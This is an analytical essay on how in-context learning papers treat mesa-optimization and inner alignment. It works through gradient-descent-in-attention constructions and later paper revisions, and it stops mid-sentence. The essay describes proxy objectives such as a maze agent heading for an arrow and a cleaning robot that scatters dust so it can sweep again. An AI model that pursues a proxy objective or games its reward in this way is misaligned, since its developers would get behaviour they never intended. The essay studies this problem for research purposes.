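# Why research on in-context learning rarely uses the idea of inner alignment

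## What in-context learning research studies and what inner alignment asks

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Inner alignment is a problem in AI safety research that arises because a trained model may itself search for good outputs according to some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Both subjects are relevant to a very small transformer that fits lines to pairs of numbers, because it can carry out a step of an optimization algorithm while it processes a prompt. Papers on in-context learning study that inner algorithm closely but seldom examine whether its objective differs from the training objective.

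### Learning from a prompt

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers and outputs a prediction of the next token. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights fixed. During training, an algorithm such as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the prediction error. After training, the weights stay fixed.

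The usual meaning of "in-context learning" goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave it tasks purely as text. In their few-shot setting, the prompt held typically 10 to 100 worked examples, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. The prompt pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends on "chien", and the model continues with "dog" without any instruction to translate. If the examples had paired each French word with its plural, the same weights would have had to produce "chiens".

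Brown and colleagues described this as learning on two timescales. The outer loop is training, which builds general skills from a huge body of text, and the inner loop uses those skills within a single forward pass. They used "in-context learning" only for the inner loop. They left open whether the model learns a task from scratch in the inner loop or only recognizes one from training. Recognition is hard to rule out for French vocabulary, since web training text very probably contains "chien" next to "dog".

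Numbers remove most of that doubt. Garg and colleagues replaced the words with a prompt of the form $x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}$, where $f$ is a function drawn at random for that prompt alone. A prompt might hold the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and end on the query 3; if $f$ is a straight line through zero, the answer is 6. A model $M$ learns a class of functions in context, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if its average loss over such prompts $P$ is small enough:

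$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}}))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and answer.

"What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?" describes a transformer with 9.5 million weights, trained from scratch on linear functions of 20 input variables. Its normalized squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt, the minimum needed to determine the function, and 0.0006 with 40. That is close to the performance of least squares, the best possible method for this problem. The network could not have done this by memorizing functions from training, because even the best match among the 32 million random functions it saw would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. It must therefore compute its answer from the examples.

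Work on such toy regression tasks makes up much of the theory of in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) still defines in-context learning much as the early papers did, as a fixed predictor adapting to examples in its context without changing its parameters. *Nested Learning* (2025) objects that formal work has narrowed a broad idea to transformers trained on next-token prediction, and applies the term to any model that adapts to a given context. Under either definition, theorists want to know which procedure the fixed weights carry out.

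### Optimizers that training produces

Alignment researchers had by then built a vocabulary for networks that contain learning or search procedures. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced this vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Producing good results doesn't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search, and the optimizing was done by the person who designed it. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, even though training optimized them for low error.

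Training does meet the definition, since gradient descent searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the criterion it applies the base objective. When a trained network runs an optimization of its own, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below" that serves as the opposite of "meta", and they call the criterion by which it selects its outputs the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and the algorithm it implements, not to a smaller agent inside it.

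Developers write the base objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, and the paper puts the consequence in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training picks the weights $\theta$ whose behaviour $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. The network uses its mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ to produce that behaviour, but training scores only the behaviour, so it can select any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour on the training data.

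A proxy objective produces good behaviour in training but differs from the intended objective in other situations. Evan Hubinger gave a simple example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. They then put it in larger mazes with the arrow at a random spot in the middle. The agent may fail to solve the larger mazes, solve them and go to the end, or solve them and go to the arrow. An agent that heads for the end and one that heads for the arrow behave the same way on the small mazes. A proxy can also lead to active harm. The paper's cleaning robot, whose mesa-objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, cleans well in training, but when it later gets the chance, it scatters the dust so that it can sweep again.

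Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from outer alignment, the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend. Even a loss function that captured those intentions perfectly would not solve inner alignment.

The paper also has an argument about when to expect mesa-optimizers. Suppose training can spend a total of $P$ bits of optimization (one bit halves the space of candidates) on an environment with $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own strategy. If training spends $f(x)$ of this on giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of searching for itself, each situation receives

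$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, the amount of optimization that training can devote to each situation approaches zero, while the network's own contribution $x$ stays the same. Diverse tasks therefore favour networks that optimize at run time. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes this as a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it predicts mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. But a regression task with a new function in every prompt is close to the extreme case of the argument, and $N$ was in the millions in the experiment by Garg and colleagues.

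### One step of gradient descent in one attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a paper from the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, showed what such run-time work could look like. They wrote down weights with which a single layer of a simplified transformer makes exactly the prediction that one step of gradient descent would make.

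Take the gradient descent side first, with a line $y = wx$ whose slope $w$ is a single number. For $N$ example pairs, the squared-error loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

and its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ changes, is

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

A step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size $\eta$, from the current slope.

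Suppose the context is (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting slope is 0 and the query is $x = 3$. The flat starting line misses the two examples by −2 and −4, so the gradient is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 2 = −5. With a step size of 0.2, the new slope is 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, the prediction at $x = 3$ is 3 and the loss falls from 5 to 1.25. With a step size of 0.4, the slope is 2, the prediction is 6 and the loss is 0. One well-chosen step can reach the minimum here because there is only one number to fit, which is generally not possible with many input variables.

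A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens. Each token is multiplied by three weight matrices to produce three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token in the context, which gives a score for each. It then sums the values, weighted by their scores, and adds the result to the token. In standard attention, softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so scores of 3 and 6 would become about 0.05 and 0.95. Linear self-attention skips this step and uses the raw scores. Practical models use softmax, as *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) notes, but the linear form is easier to analyze. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) also uses the linear form for this reason.

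In the construction, each context token holds one pair $(x_i, y_i)$. The query token is (3, 0), with a zero where the unknown answer belongs. For a line with starting slope $w_0$, the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ w_0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The keys and queries keep $x$ and drop $y$. The value is $w_0 x_i - y_i$, the starting line's error on example $i$, which is $-y_i$ when the starting slope is 0. The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the final sum by the step size divided by the number of examples.

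| Context pair | Key × query | Value | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |

The sum is −30. With a step size of 0.2, the scaling factor is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, so the layer writes −3 into the empty slot of the query token. The construction stores predictions with the sign reversed, so a final multiplication by −1 gives 3. With a step size of 0.4, the factor is 0.2, the layer writes −6, and the output is 6. Both outputs match the earlier figures.

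They have to agree, because both procedures compute one product in a different order:

$$\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x_{\text{query}} \;=\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\, x_{\text{query}})$$

Gradient descent, on the left, first calculates a slope and then applies it to the query. Attention, on the right, compares each example with the query and then adds up the results. Theorists remove softmax because it would prevent this regrouping. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) had already used the left-hand order to show that linear attention is equivalent to an idea from the early 1990s, in which one network writes temporary "fast weights" for another. Researchers disagree about whether a layer that does this arithmetic explicitly represents an objective, as the 2019 definition requires.

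A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on random linear functions with ten input variables and ten examples per prompt. The training loss depended only on the answer to the query. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's predictions almost perfectly matched those of one step of gradient descent at the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weight matrices also matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Similar predictions alone would be much weaker evidence that training had found the construction, because different algorithms could produce them.

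The layer also matched gradient descent when inputs were larger than in training. Both got worse, because training had fixed a step size that suited the original range. In the small example, doubling every number in the context, to (2, 4) and (4, 8), leaves the correct slope at 2 but changes the gradient to −20, so a step size of 0.4 overshoots to a slope of 8.

For one linear layer, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no choice of weights does better than one step of gradient descent. Networks with several linear layers generally do better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a classification task, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via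 Normalized Gradient Descent*, constructed softmax transformers whose layers each perform one step of normalized gradient descent.

Other trained transformers make predictions without using gradient descent. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, trained a small network to output the least-squares prediction and found that it had mainly learned the textbook formula, which divides the covariance of $x$ and $y$ by the variance of $x$. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the formula gives a slope of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and the prediction is again 6. This is the same output as after a gradient step of size 0.4, but a definition based on internal structure may still put the two networks in different categories.

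### Two questions about the same network

The 2019 terms fit the trained layer fairly well. The base optimizer is the training algorithm that set the layer's weights. The base objective is the squared error on the query, averaged over all training prompts. The candidate mesa-objective is $L(w)$, the squared error on the pairs in the context. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way when it extends the construction to next-token prediction.

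The base objective and the inner loss are different functions, and the developers specified only the base objective. In the example, the base objective is the squared error on the query, where $x = 3$ and the true answer is 6. It is 9 after the short step and 0 after the long one. The inner loss measures how well the line fits the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and is 1.25 after the short step and 0 after the long one.

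How well this network optimizes depends on the step size, the number of layers, the number of examples and the range of inputs over which the procedure keeps working. The overshoot to a slope of 8 is a failure to optimize well, because the layer still takes a step on the squared error of its examples, but the step is too long. This failure corresponds to the agent that cannot find its way through a larger maze.

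Another question is what the network optimizes for. Anyone can read the hand-built layer's objective from its matrices, but a trained network's objective is not visible in this way. Accuracy on familiar prompts does not reveal it either, because a network with a proxy objective would be just as accurate. For example, the agent that crosses a large maze without a wrong turn and stops at the green arrow is optimizing well for the wrong objective.

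## What papers on in-context learning say about inner alignment

A paper on in-context learning can take up inner alignment by citing Hubinger and colleagues, using the word "mesa-optimizer", examining a network whose inner objective differs from the training objective, or discussing what such a network could do outside the laboratory. A paper can do one of these without the others. Some authors use "mesa-optimizer" only as a name for an algorithm inside a network, and others document something close to a wrong objective in quite different terms. Four papers from 2022 to 2024 show most of these combinations. Three of them came to use "mesa-optimizer" and cite its source, but none was designed to test whether a network could be good at optimizing and have the wrong objective.

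### Unfamiliar prompts as a test of accuracy

Garg and colleagues describe training as meta-learning, which means training a system to be good at learning new tasks. To test how general the learned procedure was, they measured their model's error on prompts unlike those in training. With 40 examples in the prompt, the error was 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. It rose to 0.004 when all the example inputs shared one pattern of plus and minus signs and the query usually had another, to 0.028 when the slopes were three times as large as in training, and to 0.58 when the inputs were three times as large.

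These figures measure the size of the model's errors but not their cause. An error of 0.58 could come from a network that optimizes the right criterion but takes too large a step, as the single attention layer did on larger inputs. It could also come from a network whose criterion only makes sense for inputs of the usual size. Garg and colleagues were asking how robust the model was, so they didn't need to distinguish between these causes.

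One of their tests comes close to a mismatch of objectives anyway. They added random noise to the example answers, which had been exact throughout training. With noisy answers, plain least squares is no longer the best method. A regularized version does better, because it adds a penalty for large slopes and so follows the noise less closely. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the two methods give

$$w_{\text{plain}} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{10}{5} = 2, \qquad w_{\text{regularized}} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

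The added 1 is the right penalty when the noise and the slopes both have a variance of 1, as they did in the experiment. The best prediction at $x = 3$ is then 5 instead of 6.

The trained model stayed close to plain least squares, except when the number of examples was near 20, the number of input variables. Its error on noisy data also rose as the number of examples approached the number of variables and then fell again, a known property of least squares. Garg and colleagues comment that nobody could expect a model trained on exact answers to learn the regularized method.

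That explanation is fair, and it also describes a procedure that suited the training data and persisted when the data changed, as a proxy objective does. The resemblance has limits, since similar errors don't prove that the network represents a least-squares criterion, and the only harm is a slightly worse line. Still, someone thinking in the 2019 vocabulary could have described the same curve as a small failure of inner alignment.

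### Where the 2019 vocabulary appears

The other three papers are closer to that vocabulary. They are "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent", its follow-up "Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers", and a theoretical paper, "On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers" (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The table lists two versions of the first paper because the wording changed between them. ICML is the International Conference on Machine Learning.

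| Paper and version | Cites Hubinger and colleagues | "Mesa" in the main text | Treatment of the inner objective | Social consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues, December 2022 | No | No | A loss that the network builds from the prompt | No discussion |
| von Oswald and colleagues, ICML 2023 | Yes | In the abstract and introduction | The same | No discussion |
| "Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers", October 2024 | Yes | Throughout | Least squares on neighbouring items, with a case where wrong pairs enter | No discussion |
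| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | In the title and throughout | Least squares, with conditions for accurate prediction | No "direct social impact" |

All of these papers distinguish an inner loss from the training loss, but none discusses the possibility that the two objectives would lead to different behaviour and that the network follows the wrong one. The follow-up paper comes closest with the case of wrong pairs, which it treats as a problem of accuracy.

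Three papers are too few to estimate how often the field discusses inner alignment, and they are not a random selection. The first two share four authors, and Zheng and colleagues build directly on the second. But all three cite the work that introduced the problem, which made them especially likely to discuss it. The lack of such a discussion is therefore more surprising than it would be in a paper that treated its subject purely as meta-learning.

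### How gradient descent became mesa-optimization

von Oswald and colleagues released the first version of their paper in December 2022. In its abstract they concluded that trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass". In the abstract of the ICML version, from 2023, von Oswald and colleagues wrote instead that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", and explained in the same sentence that this means learning models by gradient descent in the forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues, absent from the first reference list, appear in the second.

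One sentence in the new introduction presents mesa-optimization as a recent name for "an emergent optimizer within a learned neural network" and cites the 2019 paper. In the next sentence, von Oswald and colleagues describe their own networks as one possible realization of the concept and suggest that language models may learn in context through similar mechanisms. They don't use the word in the discussion section, where they still describe training as the outer loop of meta-learning, as they had in 2022.

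The explanation is accurate but incomplete, because it includes the optimizer from the 2019 definition and omits the objective. A reader who first met the word there would learn that training can produce an optimizer, but not that Hubinger and colleagues introduced the word to discuss optimizers with the wrong objective.

The central experiment is the same in both versions, so the version that introduced the new word added no new result about what the trained attention layer optimizes for.

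Some existing results do bear on that, though. In one test, the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for a single use. At full strength its predictions soon diverged, as did those of ordinary gradient descent with a step size tuned for one step. When the researchers scaled both updates down to 75%, both losses fell steadily for 50 steps. This is useful evidence about the objective as well as the algorithm, because there would be no particular reason to expect a layer that had only learned to give good answers after one step to keep improving for another 49.

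Von Oswald and colleagues also studied how the inner loss arises. In their main set-up, each token holds an input together with its answer, so the researchers have already chosen the pairing. They also trained a two-layer network on prompts with inputs and answers in separate tokens, where the network had to learn the pairing. During training, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, and shortly afterwards the network's error dropped to that of one step of gradient descent. In their interpretation, the first layer merges each input with its answer by copying, and the second layer takes the gradient step.

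The objective depends on the pairing. A squared-error loss on (1, 2) and (2, 4) has its minimum at a slope of 2, while the same loss on the wrongly matched pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2) has its minimum at 1.6. A network that learns which tokens to pair has therefore learned part of its own objective. The revised introduction, unlike the 2022 version, describes the transformer as constructing a loss function from the data in the prompt and then learning from the gradients of that loss. Von Oswald and colleagues could then have asked what happens if the network constructs the wrong loss, but their list of future work instead covers larger models and changes to the architecture that would improve the inner learning algorithm.

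Their tests outside the training range also leave the question open. The December 2022 version compared losses on inputs drawn from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions that the networks had never encountered. Networks that repeated one layer with the same weights matched a variant of gradient descent almost exactly. Deeper networks with different weights in each layer matched it less well far from the training range. The gap might reflect a different algorithm for the same objective or a slightly different objective, and comparing losses can't distinguish the two.

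Neither version explains why the wording changed. A reviewer or co-author may have suggested the connection, or the group may have come across the 2019 paper after December 2022. Neither the new word nor the short explanation is enough to show whether the group was interested in safety or deliberately avoiding the subject.

### A toy model offered to safety researchers

In "Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers", the word has a much larger role. The networks in this paper predict the next item in a sequence of vectors. In the simplest case, each item is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise, and every sequence has a new random matrix. A network can't memorize the matrix, so it has to infer it from the items so far. The paper gives the inner objective for this as a formula:

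$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

Here $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ are the items so far and $\Phi$ is the estimate of the matrix. The sum measures how badly $\Phi$ predicts each item from the one before, and the last term penalizes large entries in $\Phi$, as in the regularized fit above. The network then uses $\Phi$ to predict the item after $s_t$.

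The researchers did consider whether this is a good objective. They argue that minimizing it amounts to finding the most probable matrix given the data, under the correct assumptions about how the sequences arise. So the inner objective is the right one for the training sequences, which answers half of the inner alignment question. The other half concerns prompts that differ from the training data, which would reveal a proxy objective.

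The same paper includes an experiment on such prompts. The researchers trained the networks on sequences in which each item determined the next, so every pair of neighbours was a valid example. They then gave the networks regression problems, with inputs and answers alternating as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. Here $x_1$ determines $y_1$, but $y_1$ is unrelated to $x_2$. The early layers still paired all the neighbours, including $y_1$ and $x_2$.

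The earlier example shows how much this can matter. Laid out in a row, the prompt is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, and the correct answer is 6. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are genuine, but pairing all neighbours adds (2, 2) and (4, 3). Without the penalty term, least squares on the four pairs gives

$$w = \frac{1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 3}{1^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 4^2} = \frac{26}{25} = 1.04$$

and a prediction of about 3.1. The arithmetic is flawless, and 1.04 is the best slope for those four pairs. The fault is in what the procedure tries to fit.

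In the experiments, the networks' error still fell as the prompts grew longer, but they settled on a worse solution than ordinary regression would have found. At the start of a prompt, the error rose before it fell. Other researchers had noticed this early rise in large language models, and the paper attributes it partly to the false pairs. Training a single extra token and placing it after each answer as a separator improved performance considerably.

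In the terms of the 2019 paper, this looks like an optimizer that keeps its competence in a new situation and applies it to an objective left over from training. The in-context learning paper describes the behaviour as sub-optimal regression, explains the mechanism and repairs it, without relating it to inner alignment. That choice is defensible, because nobody had trained the networks on regression. The prompts arguably posed a task outside their purpose, and it's a stretch to say that they departed from an intended objective. But the agent in the maze had never faced a maze with the arrow in the middle either. If its behaviour counts as an example of the problem, there seems to be little reason not to count the false pairs as at least a very mild one.

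The researchers knew about the safety literature. In the September 2023 version of their paper, they declined to comment on the risks of mesa-optimization but offered their networks as a toy model that safety researchers could study. This was sensible, since their experiments had not measured any risks. By mentioning safety research, they also told readers where the term "mesa-optimization" came from and who might find the results useful.

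The October 2024 version drops that sentence. Its discussion still cites Hubinger and colleagues and presents the networks as a concrete toy model in which mesa-optimization occurs. It also calls for more work outside the controlled setting. It no longer mentions risks or safety researchers, so the citation now supports only the claim that mesa-optimizers exist.

Like the earlier paper, this one gives no reason for its revision. The group may have cut the remark about safety to save space, to suit a different readership or to satisfy a reviewer. A wish to avoid the topic would fit this 2024 change, which left the paper's alignment vocabulary in place, but not the 2023 revision, in which the group added that vocabulary to a paper that had lacked it.

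### Mesa-optimization in the title

Zheng and colleagues, in a paper at the 2024 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), introduce mesa-optimization as a "popular hypothesis" and cite Hubinger and colleagues for it. They describe it as the hypothesis that transformers learn algorithms during training, so that running the trained network is equivalent to optimizing an inner objective on the data in the prompt.

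Zheng and colleagues use "mesa-optimization" in a considerably different sense from Hubinger and colleagues, who used it for a type of trained system that might pursue the wrong objective. For Zheng and colleagues, it is one of several explanations of in-context learning. They count eleven studies of linear regression as evidence for it, including those by Garg and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues. They also mention two alternatives: a network might infer which familiar topic a prompt belongs to, or it might perform kernel regression, which predicts an answer by averaging the answers to similar examples.

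Used this way, "mesa-optimization" names a mechanism, which researchers can confirm or reject without any view on whether the inner objective is the right one. A search for the term would therefore overstate the field's interest in inner alignment, because a paper can use it in the title and on nearly every page while addressing only how in-context learning works.

Zheng and colleagues ask when mesa-optimization emerges and what the limits of its capability are. They prove that training leads a one-layer transformer to take one step of gradient descent when the data meet a certain condition, and that this step is enough to predict the next item correctly when the data meet a stronger one. They call the stronger one a condition for the "success" of the mesa-optimizer.

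In this research, success means accurate prediction on data like the training data. This definition is natural for a study of capability, but a network with a proxy objective could also meet it.

Zheng and colleagues end their paper with a short paragraph on limitations and social impact. The limitations are technical, in that the theory covers only a transformer with one linear layer, and the general case, without the assumptions about the data and the initial weights, remains unsolved. They address social impact in one sentence, writing that the work is mainly theoretical and that "we do not see a direct social impact of our theory".

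The sentence is hard to dispute as a remark about theorems on one linear layer. Nobody will deploy such a network, and the word "direct" leaves room for indirect effects. The sentence also isn't about mesa-optimizers in general, so reading it as a dismissal of the 2019 argument would be unfair.

Reporting no social impact sits oddly with the beginning of the paper, where Zheng and colleagues motivate their work by the "profound revolution" that transformers have brought to the world. If the theory helps explain how large language models learn from a prompt, it is also relevant to the problems that Hubinger and colleagues raised about learned optimizers. There is no social impact to report if the theory applies only to the one-layer network, but then the motivation is weaker. The September 2023 version of "Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers" avoided this difficulty by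 making no claim about risk.

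## The view that toy regression tasks leave no room for a proxy goal

Perhaps papers on in-context learning seldom discuss wrong objectives because the networks they study have almost no way to learn one. A network that fits lines to random numbers takes no actions in the world, and it is hard to name another goal it could have learned instead. On this view, Zheng and colleagues overlooked nothing when they reported no direct social impact, and the gap in the literature needs no further explanation.

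### How the task keeps objectives together

The standard task comes from Garg and colleagues. For every prompt, they drew a new list of slopes $w$ and a set of inputs $x_i$ from normal distributions centred on zero. They calculated each answer exactly as $y_i = w^\top x_i$, which multiplies each input variable by its slope and adds up the results, and they scored the model by its squared error. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their attention layer on a smaller task of the same kind. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) still uses this design to train a baseline transformer.

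The agent in the maze could learn to follow the arrow because the arrow marked the end of every training maze. Regression prompts contain nothing like the arrow. The slopes change with each prompt and average zero, so no feature of the query predicts its answer from one prompt to the next. Let $g(x)$ be any fixed rule that guesses the answer from the query alone. Its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x - g(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)^2\big]$$

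The cross term vanishes because positive and negative slopes cancel. The last term can only add to the error, so the best fixed rule is to always answer zero, which is no better than having learned nothing. Training therefore works against any shortcut that ignores the examples.

A network could still use the examples and minimize the wrong quantity, but on exact data this makes little difference. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared error, the absolute error and the largest single error are all zero at a slope of 2 and nowhere else, so networks that fully minimized any of them would give identical answers. A penalty on large slopes would move the minimum, but when the examples determine the function, the penalty only reduces accuracy. If a prompt has fewer examples than variables, infinitely many linear functions fit it, but the training distribution still determines one best guess,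 the fit with the smallest slopes.

The task also has no actions. The cleaning robot's proxy did harm once the robot could scatter dust, but a regression network can only output a number. The prompt continues with the true answer whatever the network predicts, and the next prompt is unrelated. The network can't raise its score by changing its surroundings or by accepting a loss now for a gain later, so training never rewards either.

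Finally, the standard test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, where a proxy objective by definition does well. Garg and colleagues did try unfamiliar prompts, but in most of them the right answer was still $w^\top x$. Tripling the size of the inputs makes that answer harder to predict, but it doesn't separate the proxy goal from the intended one, as moving the arrow to the middle of the maze does.

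### Why theorists choose such tasks

Theorists adopted the regression task because they could analyse it rigorously, and nobody designed it to keep inner alignment out. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of open problems, explains that they wanted such a task because experiments on in-context learning are so sensitive to details of the set-up that they often contradict each other. The task, from Garg and colleagues, turned in-context learning into an estimation problem of a kind that statisticians have long studied.

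One advantage of toy regression tasks is that the best possible answer is known. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) called the experiments on sequences of vectors a "very, very toyish setting" but said it was nice to know the solution. That solution is regularized least squares, recalculated after every item, which requires inverting a new matrix each time. The researchers therefore knew which intermediate results to look for. Using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity out of a network's internal state, they could recover both the target and an approximation of the inverted matrix more accurately in later layers, though von Oswald described the plot of these results as cherry-picked. A translation prompt has no formula for the best answer, so researchers have no comparable list of intermediate results to look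 for.

The mathematics also becomes manageable. Maleki and colleagues give the prediction of a simplified linear attention layer, for a prompt with $T$ examples, as

$$\hat{y} = \Big\langle x_{T+1},\; \Theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t y_t \Big\rangle$$

The examples enter only through the sum, and training sets only the matrix $\Theta$. With one input variable, $\Theta$ is a single number and plays the same role as the step size divided by the number of examples in the hand-built layer. For this model, theorists have derived the error precisely when the number of training sequences grows with the square of the number of variables, and the prompt length and number of training tasks grow in proportion to the number of variables. Some proofs cover more realistic layers. *In-Context Learning with Representations* (2024) proves that gradient descent brings the loss of a one-layer transformer with softmax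 attention to its minimum, even with noisy answers.

The simplified layer is also good evidence that the alignment vocabulary has nothing to describe. A single number can be too large or too small, but it would be odd to ask whether it had adopted another goal.

With several variables there is slightly more room for a proxy, because training can fit $\Theta$ to whatever the training tasks have in common. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a model of this type to study what happens when the test tasks have a different structure from the training tasks. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) gives all tasks a shared structure, which it notes relatively few studies do. Suppose that in every training task the second slope is twice the first. One example with inputs (1, 1) and answer 3 then reveals slopes of 1 and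 2. A new task with slopes of 2 and 1 produces the same example, but a network that relied on the old pattern would predict 1 instead of 2 for the query (1, 0). In the low-rank paper, the trained model learns to exploit the shared structure, and under some conditions it has to trade performance on familiar tasks against robustness on unfamiliar ones. The standard task avoids this by drawing every slope independently, so the claim that regression leaves no room for a proxy applies only to that version.

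### The dispute on the Alignment Forum

Alignment researchers disagreed about whether these networks were relevant to their concerns. Much of the argument took place on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, under a December 2022 post titled *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, which summarized the first version of the work by von Oswald and colleagues. A commenter, davidad, thought readers might miss the main point, which was "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

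Defenders of this reading relied on the 2019 definition. The trained layer carries out gradient descent on a loss, and another optimizer produced the layer. The definition doesn't require the inner optimizer to be powerful or dangerous.

Another commenter accepted that the network was technically running an optimization, but argued that most of the worry does not apply to it. The worry is about consequentialist systems, which choose their outputs by predicting and ranking the effects on the real world. Such a system might seek power or resources because these are useful for many goals. A network that fits a line only compares numbers in its prompt. The commenter added that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize, and gave $(x^2 - 2)^2$ as an example. A network that searched for its minimum would only find the square root of 2 or its negative.

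A defender of the definition replied that if only power-seeking consequentialists counted as optimizers, the gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't count either. This settles the question of terminology fairly well, but the critic had been arguing about danger. A later respondent treated the two questions separately, and agreed that the networks only optimize how well an internal model fits the data in the prompt. On this account, the experiments weaken the argument that a learned optimization algorithm would be too inefficient for training to favour, which is one reason for dismissing mesa-optimization. They don't weaken the argument that training has no particular tendency to produce consequentialist optimizers. The respondent predicted that someone would find such optimizers in Decision Transformers, which are trained to predict actions from records of earlier behaviour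 and reward, but knew of no case so far.

The point about consequences is a good reason for a paper on linear regression not to discuss catastrophe, but a weaker reason not to discuss objectives, because a proxy objective need not concern the outside world. For example, the network that paired the wrong neighbours in its prompt had no effect on anything outside it.

The Forum post quotes a more fundamental objection from a commenter called nostalgebraist, who argued that it is "vacuous" to call the layer an optimizer because it cannot adapt to a different objective. Without that requirement, any program counts as an optimizer of some function, since one can always choose a function that is highest for whatever the program does. The commenter contrasted a program that can take the derivative of any function it receives with a program that computes one particular function, which happens to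 be the derivative of another. The trained layer is the second kind.

The hand-built layer from the earlier example makes this concrete. Its value matrix calculates the error on each example, −2 and −4 for a flat starting line, because the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error. The gradient of the absolute error depends only on whether each error is positive or negative:

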